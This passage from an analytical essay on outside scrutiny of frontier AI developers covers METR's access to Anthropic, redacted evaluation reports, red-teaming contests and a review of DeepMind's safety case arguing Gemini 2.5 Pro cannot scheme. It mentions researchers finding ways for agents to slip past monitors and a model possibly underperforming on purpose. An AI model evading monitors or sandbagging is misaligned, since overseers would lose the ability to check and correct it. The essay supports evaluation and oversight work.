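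Both programmes also depend on the developer's continuing consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei's comparison with banks is weak here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR can still discover a great deal while it has access, but its critics are right that a developer can end an embedded evaluator's access.

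### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI took its current name in 2025. Both have worked with developers mainly through voluntary agreements, so they too have needed a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

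Developers have given government AI institutes access that few others get. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the British institute versions of its models that would not refuse requests, along with the reasoning of the automated monitors that watch for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

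CAISI has also tested models without asking for permission. In September 2025, it evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could do this because DeepSeek publishes the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model privately and attack it for as long as they like.

A government may also be secretive. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes an undisclosed framework the US government uses to evaluate which frontier models companies may release. After the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a records request and sued, the government released 132 pages, which Marcus thinks revealed very little. If officials approve a model by secret criteria, outside critics cannot object to those criteria.

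### Researchers nobody invited, and the people affected

A university researcher with an ordinary account can ask a public model anything, but the company's terms of use may forbid much of what she wants to do, such as getting around the model's safeguards. She may lose her account if she breaks the terms, and she may worry about a lawsuit. A developer needs some such rule because its filters can't easily tell whether someone trying to extract a recipe for nerve gas is a researcher or a poisoner.

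*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or another independent body decide who counts as a genuine researcher. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter in support.

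Progress since then has been slow. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting AI researchers from the law on breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms of use, not from that law. In 2025 many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models and a central body that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a safe-harbour text for AI research in January 2026. It binds only companies that adopt it, so researchers still have to check each developer's terms before starting.

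People outside the field may know things that none of these critics do. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company has server logs that the developer lacks, but it may not realize that the intruder was a model, or whose model it was. Business customers can at least ask questions before they sign a contract, but a patient at a hospital that uses the same software has probably never heard of the safety claim.

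### What a critic can establish

In the earlier example, a developer's model failed to break into any of forty practice networks. A critic who can only send the model requests and read its replies can build similar networks and give it a week on each. She refutes the claim if the model breaks in, but if it fails, she can't tell whether it lacked the ability, held back or ran into the company's filters.

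Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to work on the model's internals and read the developer's documents. A critic with the weights can train the model further on hacking tasks and see whether this brings out an ability that ordinary requests did not.

The model's reasoning can help explain its failures. If it wrote, on thirty of the forty networks, that this looked like a test and that it had better not succeed, the developer's conclusion would no longer be supported, even though the test results would be the same. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence, because models don't always write down what determines their answers.

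Internal documents show how the developer ran the test and what else it tried. They might reveal the ten-minute limit, or an undisclosed earlier trial in which the model got into two networks. For its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It could therefore judge whether the models had crossed the company's warning threshold, whereas earlier reviewers could mostly judge only whether the published argument was coherent.

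Interviews can bring out assumptions that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the whole team thought ten minutes was too short but had a deadline. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This is a good reason to worry about lists of approved interviewees, since a company is unlikely to choose the employees most likely to criticize it.

Access alone doesn't establish anything. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published in September by the research institute Brookings, discusses how to make sure the results of outside evaluation are useful. Evaluators can spend months reading the wrong files, or find the right ones and still not know what to conclude. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and the company's were very unsure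 how to put it together. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can treat a finding as evidence when evaluators can say what they looked for and how, and when someone else could in principle repeat the work.

### How people arrange red-teaming

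Developers commission much of the red-teaming of their own models. OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, released in August 2025, or about 22 hours each on average. Other projects have used very few people with much better access. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the two started work, which testers with access only to ChatGPT could not have discovered, however many there were.

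Government teams can measure how much effort an attack takes, which can reveal improvements that a pass-or-fail result would miss. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute reported getting past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked on a wide range of biological requests in one model, but more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

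Some safety tests are open to anyone. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with support from the British institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

Anthropic has run both a closed and an open contest to break filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In the closed one, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. In February 2025 the company put a newer version online for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a single general method. The comparison is rough because the filters and questions had changed, but it suggests that a developer learns from people it would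 not have thought to invite.

In each case the organizers decided what counted as a success. A contestant in Anthropic's public test could show that the filter could be bypassed, but couldn't use the contest to argue that the company was worrying about the wrong weapon, or that thieves were more likely to steal the model than to trick it. Longino wanted critics to be able to dispute methods and assumptions as well as results. A red team confined to a fixed scope can dispute only the results.

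### Who ought to be admitted?

Developers have good reasons to admit only technical experts. Anthropic puts expertise first among the things an evaluator needs, and this includes understanding how a test can mislead when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Some of the evidence could also help someone build a weapon, so each additional reader adds some risk. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans defended a general version of this position, arguing that only people with relevant expertise should decide the technical part of a dispute, while the public should have a say in the political part. They thought people could acquire this expertise through experience, without a degree.

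The philosopher Sandra Harding gives a reason to doubt that expert critics are enough. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), she argues that scientific methods are good at removing biases on which researchers differ, because one researcher will catch another's mistake, but poor at removing biases they all share. People with similar education and employers share many biases. Harding recommends starting research from the lives of people whom existing institutions serve badly, and examining researchers' own assumptions as critically as their data, an approach she calls "strong objectivity". She does not claim that such people are automatically right, and she thinks others can learn to start from their situation too.

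Harding's argument clearly applies to evaluators of frontier models. Many of them trained in the same few fields as the developers' staff and worry about the same few catastrophes. They might all accept forty tidy practice networks as representative of real ones. A woman who runs the computers at a small clinic would know that real networks include a password on a sticky note and a machine nobody has updated since 2014. She could have explained what was wrong with the test even though she lacked the expertise to design it.

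*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how AIDS activists in the United States became credible critics of medical research as laypeople, and changed how researchers tested drugs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers wanted clean trials, in which patients took only the drug under study or a placebo, and they assumed that patients took what the trial gave them. Statisticians would not have found the error in this assumption from the data alone, but the activists knew how patients with a fatal disease behaved. Some patients had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the real drug, and some shared pills with other participants.

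Protest first got the activists attention, but Epstein argues that it was not enough to make researchers believe them. They taught themselves virology and the vocabulary of clinical trials until scientists found them worth talking to. They claimed to speak for patients, whose cooperation the trials needed. They also took sides in an argument statisticians were already having about whether a trial should be as tidy as possible or should resemble ordinary medical practice. This let them argue that broader entry rules would be fairer to patients and that doctors would also learn more about how a drug worked in the people who would take it. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on the committees that oversaw the government's AIDS trials.

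Epstein presents this as a qualified victory for laypeople. The activists who mastered the science were mostly white, well-educated gay men, and as they became more expert they drew away from other activists, who sometimes distrusted them. They also disagreed among themselves. In 1994 some of those who had once demanded faster approvals asked regulators to require a larger trial before approving the new drug saquinavir, which angered others who wanted it at once.

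His history is compatible with Collins and Evans's view, because the activists won their place by becoming experts of a kind. But an institution that admitted only qualified people in 1987 would have excluded them before they could learn. Not every critic needs to see everything. A clinic's network manager can judge whether a test resembles her workplace without seeing the model's weights or a recipe for a pathogen. Institutions should probably restrict dangerous details to a few experts and let a much wider group criticize the choice of risks and the assumptions behind the tests.

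There are small signs of this with AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by October the company was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own experts, and most people whom a model might harm have no such expertise. The AIDS activists also had leverage because researchers could not run a trial without patients, whereas a developer can finish its tests and release its model without needing the clinic.

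## Can criticism be public when the evidence is secret?

A developer can show a critic its evidence and still forbid her to tell anyone what she saw. This fits poorly with Longino's conditions, which include publicly recognized places for criticism and openly stated standards. Suppose the developer with the forty practice networks lets one outsider read its logs but forbids her to mention the ten-minute limit. Everyone else will go on believing the safety claim because she can't tell them what is wrong with it.

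Longino asks for publicly recognized forums, which need not be open to everybody. A closed committee might qualify if outsiders knew it existed, could bring objections to it and could see what happened to them. It is hard to say how much evidence such a committee could withhold before outsiders had nothing left to criticize.

### Why developers hold evidence back

Anthropic said in October that some information about its safety work is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and that some could help malicious actors. For example, if a red team finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the prompt would prove the finding, but it would also give the prompt to anyone who wants to grow the virus. The developer can block the prompt first, but a close variant may still work on the next model or on a rival's.

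There was a reason besides commercial self-interest to redact METR's November assessment. METR was investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so a full account might have shown other developers how to speed up theirs. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

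Evaluators can also lose secrets that developers give them, and an organization that holds the secrets of several rival companies is an obvious target. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, somebody stole an access key for public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near-misses.

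Finally, a developer that could not remove anything from an evaluator's report would probably show the evaluator less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment, but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed it. This argument for allowing redactions is good as long as access depends on the developer's goodwill, but a law requiring access would weaken it considerably.

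### The terms on which METR published

Developers have bargained hard over what evaluators may publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they were worried about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

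The next day METR published a statement of how it approaches risk assessment. The statement's transparency terms allow METR to tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed.

In the following weeks METR published work on Anthropic under two quite different sets of terms. Its review of 20 October covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, after Anthropic commented, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. They had started the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

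For the assessment of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR published a separate review of the risk report's section on automated research the same day, under the same redaction rules. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that under the October arrangements Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analyses. These terms were clearly better for METR, yet the November assessment was the one from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

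The most likely explanation is that METR had seen much more. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The November team spent eleven weeks on its assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. If an evaluator has seen few secrets, its review will contain little for the developer to remove, so readers should not take a lack of cuts as a sign that the evaluator was free to publish its findings.

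A right of veto also does harm that readers cannot see. If a company allows nine favourable reviews to appear and blocks an unfavourable one, the public will see only the favourable ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic ever blocked a review by METR, but outsiders would have found out only if METR had been free to tell them.

A report without redactions can also leave out evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the February report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine, so a reader who looked only for blacked-out passages would have thought it more open than it was. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. It had done better with an earlier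 report on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and described what Anthropic had removed for the public version.

### What readers can learn from a list of gaps

The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR could not describe certain key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR states that the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

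A reader can tell from this that METR's verdict rests on more than the published benchmark scores, and can see what the missing evidence is about. So she can ask for specific items and hold the conclusion less firmly until someone provides them.

She can also compare the published analysis with the verdict. In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering the secret evidence, METR settled on about two, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The two ranges are so similar that the secret evidence probably did not overturn the public analysis. But she cannot tell from the table whether that evidence strongly supported the figure or whether some of it suggested a higher figure and some a lower one, roughly cancelling out.

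Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it is allowed to publish. He could be right, since METR called the unpublished evidence the most informative. But METR also found much of that evidence open to several interpretations, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous. Another team with the same documents might have settled on 1.4, and readers of the public report could not have explained why that team was wrong.

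A list of redactions also doesn't cover evidence that the evaluator never had. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has checked the split.

Readers also cannot judge whether a redaction was necessary, because they cannot tell whether the passage could help a rival without seeing it. METR has seen the passage, but it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR also warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives the reviewers best placed to call a redaction excessive a reason not to do so.

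### Should readers have to trust an evaluator's judgement?

In September, Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argued that evidence about AI risk should be public as far as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. She starts from the immaturity of the field, which has no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too general for anyone to prove or disprove.

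Cotra concludes that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims. In her view, evaluators should act more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a risk, look for inventive ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

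She expects that companies could copy one another's safety practices and that scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Companies now struggle to learn from one another because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward, and public documents leave out the practical details. The outside scientists would probably strike a different balance between speed and safety, because they stand to be harmed if people lose control of AI and would gain much less than a company's employees from moving faster.

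Publication would also let people evaluate the evaluators. If someone spends two months inside a company and gives only a one-line verdict, readers cannot tell whether they worked hard or were easily impressed. A company could exploit this by inviting evaluators likely to be friendly. That would be much harder if evaluators had to publish their evidence and explain how they analysed it.

Cotra admits that nobody can publish everything. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents describes how METR investigated but omits the prompts and code it used. She still thinks that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. Readers can't do that with the November assessment, in which METR itself wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

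Anthropic's approach leaves more of the judging to evaluators, who get deep access and then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. That could happen without anyone else understanding them better. Because Anthropic also expects evaluators to publish some evidence, its approach differs from Cotra's only in degree, though the difference was large in November.

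The choice between them depends mainly on how settled the methods are. When an inspector certifies a petrol pump, drivers don't ask to see her measurements, because any competent inspector would have got the same result. But METR's staff did not all agree on how fast Anthropic was speeding up, even though they had the same evidence. A verdict reached that way depends a good deal on the judgement of the people who reached it, so Cotra is right that readers should be able to examine more than the verdict.

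Cotra's case for publication is weaker for some subjects than for others. She wants companies to learn from each other's methods of training and monitoring, and a rival that copies a good monitoring system makes everyone safer. But a rival that reads how Anthropic has sped up its research may speed up too. The learning that Cotra counts as a benefit would then be the harm that Anthropic is trying to prevent. Evidence transparency therefore seems a sensible default for incidents and safeguards, but a much harder demand to make about the pace of research.

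### When a few people read on everyone's behalf

One compromise is a chain of trust, in which a few people see all the evidence, others see part of it, and the public gets a summary that marks what was left out. Anthropic and METR tried a simple version. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so at least one outside organization knew what the public was missing.

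Such a chain can improve what the public learns. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism that nobody could have made from the public version alone.

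Someone who believes a claim because METR believes it is still taking it on trust, though from METR rather than Anthropic. She has good reasons to trust METR. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it does use a significant amount of free access to their models. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that person's work was reviewed by a colleague without this conflict. These safeguards make a self-serving mistake less likely, but they don't expose the argument to anyone who might think of an objection that METR missed.

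The questions Longino asks of a scientific community also apply to groups with privileged access to secrets, though she does not discuss them. Such a group is a critical community only if its members differ enough to notice one another's assumptions and are free to say what they notice. The November team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR also has strict secrecy rules, which it described in February. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may read the model's output, and even among themselves they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. A developer would be foolish to share secrets with an organization that lacked such rules, but the rules may also keep the evidence from a colleague who would have spotted a mistake.

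As Harding's argument implies, adding more people with the same training would not help much. It would be better if someone other than the developer chose some of the people, and if a separate team examined the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the teams disagreed, the public would learn how much the conclusions depended on judgement. It also helps when a group admits to internal disagreement, as METR did, and it would help more if the dissenters explained their reasons.

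Outsiders must also be able to submit objections. A clinic's IT administrator may not see the developer's forty practice networks, but she could ask whether any of them included a machine that nobody had updated for years. An evaluator who had seen the networks could answer yes or no without describing them. If the answer were no, the public would have a serious objection to the safety claim, and an attacker would have learned almost nothing. When outsiders cannot ask such questions, the people with access only issue verdicts, and the public has to trust them instead of the developer.

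A British parliamentary committee is now trying to see the unredacted text of METR's assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that has to scrutinize AI developers. He added that Anthropic's answer reinforced the concern that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

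Judging by the reasons each side has given, Byrne has the better argument. A rival would learn nothing from members of Parliament who read the report in confidence, unless one of them leaked it. Anthropic may well fear a leak, but White does not mention one in the letter. It is less certain how much the committee would add. Its members would need expert advisers to make sense of estimates of algorithmic progress, and if they announced only that they were reassured or alarmed, the public would have to take one more verdict on trust. They do have the advantage that Anthropic did not choose them. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

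### Which secrets can developers keep?

Keeping evidence secret does little to hinder critics if they can test the same assumption without it. The developer in the example could reasonably withhold the layout of its practice networks, because a future model might find the layout online and pass the test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Critics could still judge the test if the developer explained how it built the networks and published a few samples. Red-teamers can also withhold the exact wording that defeats a filter, but they should report how long they searched and how often the wording worked, and let another trusted expert confirm their findings.

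Other facts matter far more to critics than to attackers or rivals. They include the time limit on a test, the tools the model had, any earlier trials the developer left out, what evaluators asked for but did not get, and the developer's doubts about its own estimate. Anthropic's public wording about the factor of two left out the company's view that the real figure might be higher, and knowing of that doubt could not have helped a competitor train a better model. Disclosing that testers stopped after ten minutes would not help a serious attacker either, because such an attacker would try for longer anyway.

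Secrets are hardest to handle when they are themselves the evidence. A critic cannot properly assess how quickly AI is improving Anthropic's methods without learning something about those methods. Anthropic could publish ranges instead of exact figures, or release the details once they were out of date. But as Brinsa points out, a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation, so a six-month delay matters more as research speeds up. The division of computing power between capability and safety looks like an easier case, since critics could learn a lot about the company's priorities from a rough percentage, while rivals would probably learn very little about how to train a model.

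Some evidence will still have to stay secret, and readers should be less confident in claims that depend on it. A legislator can reasonably act on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but she should treat it as the opinion of a few careful, well-placed people, which outsiders have not yet been able to check.

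## By what standards can a safety case be judged?

A critic who has read every log still has to show that her objection matters. Suppose she says ten minutes per practice network was too short a test, and the developer says it was enough. If both accept that testers must give a model as much time as a real attacker would take, she can settle the dispute by finding out how long real attacks take. Without a shared standard, each can keep their own view. Longino made public standards one of her conditions partly for this reason.

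Safety engineers have fairly detailed standards for setting out an argument. But nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to call a frontier model safe, and developers mostly write their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger precautions.

### Setting out an argument so that others can attack it

Many safety engineers use a notation called Claims-Argument-Evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is what somebody observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The developer with the forty practice networks could write its case like this:

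- Claim: the model cannot break into a company's network.
- Argument: a model that could do so would have broken into at least one of the practice networks.
- Evidence: the model failed on all forty.

The critic can accept all forty failures and still dispute the argument. Engineers call her objection a defeater, meaning a doubt or counter-argument that, if it stands, undermines a step in the case. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, as when another team gets the model into six networks. Her complaint about the time limit challenges only the reason for believing the claim, which may still be true.

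Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built a method called Assurance 2.0 around such doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers go through the whole case, list every doubt they can find, called a "defeater", and attach each one to the step it threatens. The developer must then resolve these doubts. If any remain, it must assess the risk they pose, tell the people who will rely on the case, and get them to accept that risk.

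METR's reviewers use a looser standard. In May, they reviewed Anthropic's February report and grouped their main criticisms under two headings, analytical rigour and adequacy of information. They also advised Anthropic to survey more of its staff, give them finer-grained answer options and report evidence that would reveal AI progress sooner. A reviewer can apply these headings to a report in any format, but has to decide case by case what counts as rigorous.

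### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, so it did not have to show that the model's aims were good, which is harder.

The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what its circumstances are. DeepMind supports this claim with published research and its own analysis of threats. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and supports this with the model's results on test tasks.

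If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. In symbols, let H stand for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness:

- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

This structure partly protects DeepMind against a bad test, because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. But it also makes the argument depend heavily on the first line. If a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, its poor results on the stealth tests would no longer support the conclusion, and DeepMind would have to rely on the awareness tests alone.

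### What six outside reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues were a team of six who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately so that they wouldn't influence each other. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the bias of authors who want to show that it is safe.

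The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do. They could then see that the safety case lacked some quite basic things, including a definition of "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and had written that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers answered that, since society has not agreed on a definition, DeepMind must tell readers what scale of harm it means. Before they could go on, they had to choose their own definition, which was more than a billion dollars in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

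DeepMind also did not make clear where the model would be working. It wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in Android could do far more harm than a mistake in a research team's experiment. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

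Their most serious objection concerned the claim about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging them, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of analogy. They then looked for counter-examples, and found two companies where ordinary controls had failed without anybody being stealthy:

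- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of a billion dollars for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the much better example. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its claim was about sabotage. That would narrow the claim, but the analogy would still fail, because DeepMind was relying on ordinary oversight to catch dangerous actions, and at CrowdStrike ordinary oversight missed one that nobody was trying to hide. DeepMind also cited published research on situational awareness, but according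 to the reviewers, it supported at most the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

### How much do the test results prove?

The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported each claim. They used confirmation theory, which compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio.

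The forty practice networks show why this matters. A model that can't break into networks will certainly fail on all forty. Suppose a model that can break in would also fail on all forty nine times out of ten, because ten minutes per network is so short. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should now be about 53 percent confident that the model can't break in. If the model had a week for each network, and a capable one would fail on all forty only once in a hundred times, the ratio would be 100, and that person should be about 99 percent confident.

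Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades for Gemini instead of numbers like these, because the inputs would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. The two people who did this work thought it had forced them to examine the evidence properly, but they did not find the grades directly useful. So even a team with an established method could not turn the test results into a probability that others would have to accept.

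### Arguing the other side

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked the two abilities, because the awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed. In another, they argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what it involved, and that a model differs from an employee in important ways, such as how much work it produces for people to check.

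The last counter-case was that DeepMind had tested the product but had given no evidence about the organization and process that made it. The reviewers argued that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never accept product tests alone for a system that could cause severe harm.

Some of the faults matter only to people who accept the reviewers' method. The reviewers listed DeepMind's "or" claim as a departure from the rules of CAE, although the claim is logically valid and DeepMind had not promised to follow those rules. Bloomfield helped write both the CAE guidance and the review. The reviewers also judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to approve the model, which it may not have done. But under any method, a company must define severe harm before it can show that a model will not cause it.

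The standard for unresolved doubts is harder to assess. DeepMind itself named several defeaters that it called important, but thought its case would hold in the near future anyway. It neither estimated the risks they posed nor explained why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could accept the remaining risk on that basis. They are right about the missing explanation. But if a standard requires developers to remove every credible doubt about a frontier model, they may never meet it, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. A standard that every developer fails won't help a customer choose between them, though developers can still use it to decide what to work on.

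A developer could follow most of the reviewers' recommendations without new science. It should state which decision the safety case supports, describe the system and its setting, and explain how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it. The reviewers thought an expiry condition was particularly important because DeepMind's engineers are trying to give later models some of the abilities whose absence makes Gemini 2.5 Pro safe. A developer should also name the parts of the case it considers weakest. If it has to keep some evidence secret, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

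Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list. They could save a lot of time by working closely with the developer. Barrett and colleagues found grounds for rejecting the case very early, and with closer contact they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

### The objection from York

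Feakins and colleagues, three researchers at the University of York, think that many frontier safety cases have similar faults. They object that the writers concentrate on the moment of release, as the first section described. They also criticize a proposal by Hilton and colleagues to split the work into separate cases, such as one for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. Separate cases could therefore miss hazards that a single case would catch. Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the reverse, because a careful organization matters more when people cannot see how a powerful system works.

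Feakins and colleagues warn that careless borrowing from other fields has already misled people. Bowen and colleagues, for instance, took British military rules to mean that a developer only has to confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that the military keeps reassessing equipment until it is retired.

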